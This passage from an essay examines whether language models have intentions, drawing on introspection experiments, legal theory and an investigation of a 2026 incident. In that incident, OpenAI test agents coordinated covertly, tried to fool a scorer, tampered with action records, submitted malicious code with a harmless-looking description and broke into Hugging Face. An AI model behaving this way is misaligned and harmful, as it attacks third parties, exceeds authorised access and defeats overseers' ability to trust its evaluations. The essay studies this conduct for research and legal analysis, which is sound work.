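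In other cases a model reports a choice it seems not to have made. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan gives the example of a chatbot that agrees to think of an object for a game of twenty questions. When the user gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits all its answers. But if the user regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits the answers equally well. A child who did this would be cheating, because she is supposed to have chosen the object at the start.

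### Words the model disowns

Adults can usually tell whether they meant to say something or it just slipped out. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested whether Claude models can do the same. Lindsey showed a model a sentence and asked what word came to mind. Before it could answer, he put a random word, such as "bread", into its reply. When he asked whether it had meant to say "bread", it usually said it was an accident.

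Lindsey then repeated the experiment, but added activity for "bread" to the model's activations while it was reading the sentence. The model was less likely to disown the word, and it made up a reason for having thought of bread. Adding activity for an unrelated word was less effective, and adding activity for "bread" only after the word had appeared had no similar effect. The model was apparently using its own earlier activity to judge whether it had meant the word. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models Lindsey tested, and weaker in many of the others.

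This experiment comes closer than the others to a model reporting an intention, but the report was false. Lindsey had put "bread" into the reply himself, so the activity he added earlier did not produce it. The model reported that it had meant to write a word it had not written, like the children who say they meant to kick when a doctor taps their knee. It seems to check whether the word matches what was already active, rather than whether that activity led to the word. In normal use, activity that matches the word has also led to it, so the check would usually give the right answer.

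### Detecting an inserted thought

In another experiment, Lindsey told the models that he might insert "thoughts" into their activations, and asked whether they noticed one and what it was about. To make a thought about bread, he recorded a model's activations when it was asked to talk about bread, and subtracted its average activations for other words. With the best settings, Opus 4.1 noticed the thought and named it correctly in only about 20 per cent of trials. But in 100 trials with nothing inserted, none of the publicly released models claimed to notice anything.

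Lindsey counted an answer as a success only if the model reported noticing something *before* it mentioned the concept. The order matters because added activity tends to make a model talk about the concept, and the model could then infer what had happened from its own words. In Lindsey's example, a model with an impulse to say "love" might begin "I am thinking about" and finish with "love" without having recognised anything about its own state.

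In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest public models, Qwen and Llama. They excluded garbled and irrelevant replies from the results. Qwen detected an inserted concept up to 54 per cent of the time, depending on where in the model they inserted it, but never named the right concept more than 14 per cent of the time. The figures for Llama were 32 and 13 per cent. Three quarters of Qwen's wrong answers were "apple", regardless of the inserted concept. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is.

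Some of the detections may come from a tendency to say yes. With one of the better settings, Qwen also said yes 29 per cent of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and 16 per cent of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It said yes more often when asked about a thought inserted into Qwen itself, so this tendency doesn't explain all the detections. But with many other settings, Qwen was as likely to say that a different model had received a thought as to say that it had received one itself.

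Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that even the genuine detections show a model monitoring its own states. They added trials in which they left the activations unchanged but used text that pushed the model towards some concept. Four public models often mistook these for trials with an inserted thought, even after they had been told the difference. The researchers also point out that a simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever some total inside the model was too high. Such a rule would often be right without involving any thought about the model's own state.

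The answers also depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports that giving one Llama model a document about introspection reduced its accuracy from 75 to 38 per cent, whereas a similar document helped a Qwen model. A model can also answer wrongly even when the information is present inside it. When Lederman and Mahowald's models denied noticing anything, activity in their middle layers often favoured "yes" over "no" 10 to 1,000 times as strongly as when nothing had been inserted.

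These criticisms are weaker against the experiment with "bread". A general sense that something is unusual would not explain why activity for the right word had more effect than activity for another word. However, the model could be estimating how likely it had been to say "bread", which it could do without representing anything as its intention. The figures for all these experiments may also be too low for newer models, since Lindsey tested no model later than Opus 4.1.

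### Describing a trained disposition

Another group of experiments is closer to Anna's situation, because the behaviour comes from training. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to behave in certain ways without describing the behaviour to them. As Lindsey recounts, models that had learned to make risky choices called themselves "risk-seeking" when asked how they decide between lotteries. Plunkett and colleagues trained two versions of GPT-4o to weigh the features of each option in proportions the researchers had picked at random. The models could then report these proportions fairly accurately, without seeing any of their own choices.

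These models can correctly report a disposition that nobody told them they had. But a disposition is different from an intention. A man can know that he drives recklessly without ever intending to. A model's "I take risks" may therefore be closer to a prediction, like "I'm going to sneeze", than to a statement of intention, like "I'm going to wave". According to Singh and colleagues, Plunkett and colleagues themselves allow that their models might be reporting stored knowledge rather than observing a decision as they make it.

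The self-description might not require separate knowledge. In a study that Lindsey also describes, Wang and colleagues restricted training to adding one fixed pattern to a model's activations. The model still learned both to take risks and to describe itself as risk-seeking. A pattern that favours risk could make the model choose the riskier lottery and also make the word "risk-seeking" more likely, without the model using information about its choices or their causes.

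A model might also find out what it would do by running through the decision. *Looking Inward* (2024) reports that models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models trained on the same data, and that their predictions changed when their behaviour did. Singh and colleagues note that such a model could be simulating its own response. People do this too, as when someone imagines a menu to work out what she would order. Song and colleagues found a less interesting explanation for some of these results, which is that models predict similar models well and a model is most similar to itself.

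### Putting the three parts together

None of these experiments found a single state that determines what a model does, controls how it does it and can be reported by the model. The rhyming models had a state that controlled the line, but nobody asked them about it. Lindsey's models reported on a state that had not produced the word. In the experiments on risk, the models described a general tendency.

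A better experiment would combine the first two. Researchers could give a model the line about the carrot and, when its activations represent "rabbit", ask whether the next line will end with the name of an animal. They would then suppress "rabbit" so that the model plans for "habit", and ask again. The text would be the same both times, so a change from yes to no would have to come from the plan. Asking about an animal also prevents the model from passing just because "rabbit" is the word it is most inclined to say. If its answer and its line changed together in most poems, researchers would have much better reason to say that it can report what it is about to do.

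### Whose intention it would be

Even a successful experiment would not show whether the intention belonged to the model or to a character it was playing. When a villain in a novel says "I shall burn down the barn", the novelist does not intend arson. Shanahan thinks a chatbot's words are often like the villain's, because the model is playing a character. This would explain the game of twenty questions, where the model only has to write what someone who had chosen an object would say. *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory 2023) similarly treats talking to a chatbot as a kind of make-believe.

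The comparison works well when a model only produces text, because a fire in a story can't burn anyone, but it works less well when the model can act. An actor playing a pickpocket who really takes a wallet from someone in the audience has taken it on purpose. Similarly, a model playing a helpful assistant may say it will delete a file and then delete it. Even if the assistant is a character, something chose the file and deleted it. Reinforcement can also favour one character over another, as it did in the model that learned to answer one set of questions and refuse the other, so attributing an intention to a character does not make it less real.

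In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers asks which of several things a user is talking to. One candidate is the model, which is the same for everyone who uses it. Suppose one user asks for a story in French and another asks for the same story in English. If the model is the agent, it intends to write the story in both languages at once. Another is the machine running the model, but a conversation can move from one machine to another between replies. Chalmers prefers a virtual entity tied to a single conversation and its memory. On this view, one entity intends to write the story in French and another intends to write it in English, and each lasts as long as its conversation.

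Baker thought that a computer's "I" was only another name for the computer. If Chalmers is right, the "I" doesn't refer to the computer at all. His answer also fits prior intentions best, because an entity that promises at the start of a conversation to finish with a summary still has the promise in its memory at the end. But it has the promise mainly as text it can reread, so keeping the promise may be more like following a note on the fridge than remembering a decision.

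Chalmers calls these entities quasi-agents, with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, which leaves open whether they have genuine minds. Congdon (2025) objects in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* that this account concentrates on the mechanics of the conversation and leaves out phenomenology, or what experience is like. The objection is fair if the question is whether anyone is there to talk to. It matters less for intention, unless only a conscious being can intend something, a claim that would need a separate argument.

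### The case for and against

The best case for attributing intentions to language models starts from evidence that they represent the world. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that these models meet the conditions set by the leading philosophical theories of representation. They cite a model that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves, without being given the rules or a picture of the board. Researchers could work out from its activations which squares were black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent.

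A model can represent a game board without wanting to win. Goldstein and Levinstein think a model has beliefs and desires only if its behaviour is stable enough for goals to be the best explanation. They find some evidence of this when models play games, but do not think it is decisive. Stability is a reasonable requirement, because a model that abandons its plan whenever somebody rephrases the request barely had a plan. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue more directly that models have beliefs and desires because they can answer questions and make suggestions. This argument relies heavily on the models' words, which sceptics distrust.

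On the other side, Zhang and Varshney, in *Conceptualizing Agency*, start from Anscombe's idea of practical knowledge and argue that a model's explanations only simulate giving reasons, because a model is not conscious and can't take part in the human practice of asking for reasons and responding to them. But they assume without argument that models aren't conscious. Anscombe also attributes intentions to a cat, which nobody asks for reasons, so on her account a creature can have intentions without taking part in that practice.

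Another argument against language models having intentions is that a machine can only work or malfunction, whereas a person can also get something wrong on purpose. Studies of a model's activations could test this. If a model represented the right answer but gave a wrong one because of a state directed at some other goal, "malfunction" would be a poor description of the error.

The evidence so far suggests that some models have states that resemble an intention in action, at least over the length of a line of verse. It also suggests that they can sometimes detect changes in their own activity, but not reliably enough for anyone to trust their reports of what they intend.

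### Words before actions

Anna kicked, reached and waved long before she could say "I'm going to wave". A language model learns to state intentions before it learns to act. It first learns to predict text in which people often say what they will do, so it can complete a sentence that begins "I will" before it has done anything except predict words. Lindsey says that human writing gives models "a playbook for *acting* like introspective agents", whether or not they are.

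A model's words are weaker evidence of intention than a child's, because the model is more likely to produce them without the intention. Suppose a child says "I'm going to wave" 30 per cent of the time when she intends to wave and 3 per cent of the time when she doesn't. If the chance that she intended to wave was 50 per cent before she spoke, it is now 91 per cent. A model that has read millions of such sentences might write "I will" 90 per cent of the time if it had an intention and 80 per cent of the time if it didn't, so its words would raise a 50 per cent chance only to 53 per cent. These figures are invented, and a child also repeats things she has heard, but she has heard far fewer such sentences and has usually shown what she wants in other ways first.

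A model may still come to mean what it says, even if it learns words before actions. On Sellars's account, Anna connects the thought "I will now raise my hand" with the movement, whereas a model that has only read text connects it with other sentences, such as "She raised her hand". If later training rewards the model for writing "I'll run the tests" and then running them, it also learns to connect words with action. Lindsey's results suggest that this later training matters, because models that had only learned to predict text claimed to notice inserted thoughts about as often when there were none as when there were some.

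A model's announced plan might guide its actions even more directly than a child's does, since the model reads the plan again before each step. But both people and models can announce a plan after making up their minds for other reasons. Maar and colleagues mention experiments in which researchers nudged a model towards a wrong answer and it wrote out reasoning to justify that answer. Although the reasoning came before the answer, the model must already have been heading for that answer when it wrote the reasoning. Researchers would therefore have to change the announced plan and see whether the model does something different, because, as with Vygotsky's children, words that come before an action don't necessarily guide it.

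## Attributing intention after an AI incident and in law

After a real AI incident, investigators may have only the system's records to work from, whereas researchers studying how a model rhymes can rerun it as often as they like. What the investigators conclude the system was trying to do can affect what its developers change and who is held responsible for the harm.

In July 2026 hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI reported that the agents did it to steal solutions to the test. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded instead that the agents mainly wanted to know how the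 scorer worked. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They used AI models to analyse the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and read selected parts themselves.

### What the agents were after

In the test, ExploitGym, each agent had to retrieve a piece of data called a flag by using a particular flaw in a program. Its developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs can't be exploited in the intended way, so many agents had an impossible task. About 1,200 agents that should have been working alone found a way to leave messages for each other. Within hours they worked out how to produce any flag without solving the task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and they believed the scorer would check their transcripts and fail them for getting the flag the wrong way. They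 set out to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The agents were mistaken about the scorer. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI's version never checked how an agent got its flag, so an agent could have passed by handing in the flag it already had. The mistake is good evidence of what the agents were trying to do. If they had wanted only the flag, they would have stopped when they got it. Their days of work on fooling a check that didn't exist are hard to explain unless they represented such a check and were trying to pass it. This resembles Davidson's original version of the standard story, with a false belief in place of a true one.

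METR's claim about why they attacked Hugging Face in particular rests on weaker evidence. The investigators took 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and had an AI model label every motive it found in their written reasoning:

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or transcripts of other attempts | 89 |
| Getting shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
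| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Carrying out another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to exploit | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Nearly all the agents mentioned both the scorer and solutions or transcripts. When the model had to pick one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 per cent and solutions or transcripts for about 30 per cent. METR did not have time to check these labels in detail. It also thinks the two motives were often hard to separate, because an agent might have wanted transcripts for some purpose other than finding a solution. METR's conclusion is a reasonable reading of the agents' reasoning, but these figures couldn't settle a close dispute about it.

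### Purposes, outcomes and "I"

The agents' behaviour was clearly purposive, and some of it looks outcome-directed. One agent prepared a script that would tell the others something about the scorer after its own run had ended. Minutes before submitting its work, it deleted the script because it estimated that the script's extra trick would help in fewer than 5 per cent of cases and might ruin its result in more than 20 per cent, an estimate that an agent acting from habit would not have needed.

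It is less clear that every agent joined the attack because it expected to gain from it. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours, over 90 per cent joined quickly, often with no clear idea of how joining would help them. A researcher told METR that the agents' training had included working with other agents in certain cases. Some may therefore have joined much as Ben waves at a coat, because a request from another agent triggered a trained response.

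One way to check whether the agents joined the attack for what it could achieve is to see whether they gave up when Hugging Face turned out to hold nothing useful. Activity did fall, but a large number of runs had just ended for reasons METR couldn't discover. A leading agent seemed to lose interest after others found no link between Hugging Face and the program it hoped to replace, but its transcript stops soon afterwards. The evidence that the agents acted to bring about an outcome is stronger for their general effort to fool the scorer than for each agent's decision to join the attack.

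The evidence of first-person intentions is weaker still, though it includes close parallels to Perry's trail of sugar. Several agents set alarms to report when the scorer read their flag, then triggered the alarms by touching the flag themselves and had to apologise to the others for the confusion. Another agent found messages that it had sent but did not remember sending, because a reset had wiped part of its history, and it reasoned about how this could have happened.

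To sort out such confusions, an agent has to connect a record with its own activity. But the warehouse robot that discovers its own oil leak can do that too, perhaps by matching a number. The agents' pronouns don't help much, since an agent would often write "we" when it was apparently thinking only of itself. The agents kept track of which actions were their own, at least some of the time, but METR's evidence doesn't show that any of them had an intention of the form "I shall do A".

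### Reading, rerunning and asking

Investigators can look for a system's motives in its reasoning, in what it does when they change its circumstances, and in its answers to their questions.

Written reasoning has the advantage that the system produced it at the time. These agents also seem to have written quite candidly. At least a fifth of them showed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their actions, but they discussed it openly in their reasoning, and METR found no sign that they tried to disguise that reasoning. They wrote that they were tampering to fool the automatic scorer, and METR found only rare and weak signs of an aim to deceive people. The tampering alone would not have shown which of these they intended, and the difference matters a great deal in judging how dangerous they were.

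However, reasoning that comes before an action doesn't always guide it, and this reasoning was hard to read. It was full of abbreviations and private names, and METR marks several passages whose meaning it could only guess. There was also far too much for three people to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had supplied about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. It tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-looking description, and the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR says it could not rule out that the model had misled it deliberately.

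Rerunning a system with one thing changed is closer to a devaluation test. *Why Did My Model Do That?*, a study of the motives behind models' misbehaviour, describes such changes as by far its most effective way of checking an explanation. The study reports that in one case DeepSeek R1 deceived because it was trying to be consistent with its own earlier behaviour, which was part of the constructed scenario.

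Investigators can't easily tell what a change to the prompt has altered in a model. *Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking-like Behavior in LLMs* found that how much models exploited loopholes in four scenarios depended heavily on the prompt's wording. If a model stops cheating after such a change, the investigators may have removed its motive, or their new sentence may have made it more cautious.

Investigators could test whether the agents were looking for the scorer or the solutions by building a simulated site and telling some agents that it held only solutions and others that it held only the scorer's code. If many more agents tried to get the code, METR's conclusion would be much better supported, provided that neither message sounded like permission to break in. Giving the agents the real scorer's code would not be enough. Whichever they had been looking for, they would discover that nobody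 checked their transcripts, hand in their flags and lose interest in Hugging Face. Any test that supplies an outcome and watches whether the agent stops, as in Ward and colleagues' definition of intention, has this problem when two outcomes are both means to the same end.

METR couldn't do anything like this with the model behind about 95 per cent of the agents. OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident and closed it to researchers, so nobody could question it either.

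METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models from several developers that cheated on tasks by exploiting errors in the scoring code or interfering with the set-up. When asked, the models disavowed such strategies and showed that they knew the user did not want this behaviour. METR concluded that they had not simply misunderstood the user.

What a model says after an incident is weak evidence of what it was trying to do at the time. It might judge its own cheating as it would a stranger's, by comparing the transcript with the instructions. Experiments on introspection also give little reason to trust a model's account of its own earlier states. The answer does show that the model can recognise cheating, but the model may not have recognised it while it was acting.

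In the Hugging Face case, the agents' reasoning at the time helps fill this gap. One wrote that the attack was "outside intended scope" but that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were doing it. Another decided that the activity was malicious and stayed out of it. At least some of the agents knew that they were going beyond their task as they did it. They could still have gained access on purpose, as a means to something else, without caring that it was unauthorised. Anscombe's man at the pump similarly knows that the water is poisoned, but he pumps to earn his wages.

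### Judging the people behind a risky agent

The law distinguishes between what someone aims at and what they merely know will happen. The American Model Penal Code, for example, treats purpose and knowledge as different degrees of guilt, above recklessness and negligence. But courts don't always need to know what a person was thinking. Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent* (2026), give the example of *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), in which a man who had signed an agreement to sell his farm said he had been joking. The court held him to the agreement because his words and conduct had given the buyer good reason to think he was serious.

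They also cite *Garratt v. Dailey* (1955), in which a five-year-old boy moved a chair just as a woman was about to sit on it. In law, he could have intended her fall without wanting to hurt her, if he knew with substantial certainty that she was about to sit where the chair had been.

The law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argued in 2024 that AI programs are like agents that create risks but have no intentions. They proposed applying objective standards, such as reasonable care, to the people and companies behind the programs. Under this approach, a court would examine OpenAI's precautions and would not need to know whether the agents at Hugging Face wanted the scorer's code or the solutions. METR learned from an OpenAI presentation that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. In early July, OpenAI paused some tests to address a security weakness that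 agents had exploited, and it restarted them on 7 July. A court could ask whether OpenAI had done enough by then, which METR's investigation did not cover.

Gervais and Nay call this kind of view "metaphysical denial" and object that it overlooks how often the law attributes intent without looking for a mental state. This criticism seems unfair to Ayres and Balkin, who describe attributing intentions as one of the law's two basic strategies for dealing with things that have none.

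A better objection is that a court can't decide what care was reasonable without deciding what a developer should have foreseen, which depends partly on what the system pursues. Closing the route by which a program did damage may be enough if the program merely has a fault, but a program that is trying to get a passing score may look for another route. Two companies that took the same precautions might therefore deserve different verdicts. Ayres and Balkin could answer that a court needs to recognise only outcome-directed behaviour here, not intention. This is a good answer, but courts will still have to hear evidence about what AI systems are trying to achieve.

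### Treating conduct as intentional for a legal purpose

Gervais and Nay think the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional when doing so is useful, without deciding whether the system really has intentions. When it is useful can differ between contracts, accidents and crimes. They would attribute the conduct to the people or companies responsible for the system, and they don't want to make AI systems legal persons. American law already does something similar with contracts that "electronic agents" make without human review, where the necessary intent comes from the decision to use the system.

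They propose weighing several factors to decide other cases. They also ran experiments on features that courts take as signs of intent in people, including autonomy, persistence and initiative. In one experiment, an AI agent had to build a working server despite faults the researchers introduced, such as missing software and blocked permissions. In 50 trials, it never switched to a different goal, even when it gave up. It rarely just repeated a failed command, and it sometimes started again in another programming language.

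This is evidence of flexible, purposive behaviour, like that of Okrent's lion. But the researchers had told the agent what to build, so its persistence shows that it stuck to its instructions. The faults made the server harder to build but no less worth building. The researchers could have better tested whether the agent's work depended on the outcome by telling it halfway through that nobody needed the server any more.

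The approach has a more serious problem when it is used to assign blame. A company can be guilty of an intentional crime because the law attributes to it a state of mind that an employee really had. If nobody at the company intended what an AI system did, and the law treats the system as intending it only because doing so is useful, the company is being blamed for an intention that nobody had. For instance, if a court had attributed the agents' apparent knowledge to OpenAI, the company might count as having knowingly broken into Hugging Face, although the agents broke in on their own.

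Gervais and Nay can point out that courts sometimes combine what several employees knew and attribute the total to the company, even if no one person knew it all. But each piece of that knowledge belonged to somebody. The fiction also does less harm in contract law, where people mainly need to know whether they have a deal, than in criminal law, where the punishment depends on what the defendant meant or knew. For crimes, Gervais and Nay themselves recommend limited use of recklessness and endangerment offences, which would concern the risks people take when they put a system to use, so the two approaches are close on this point.
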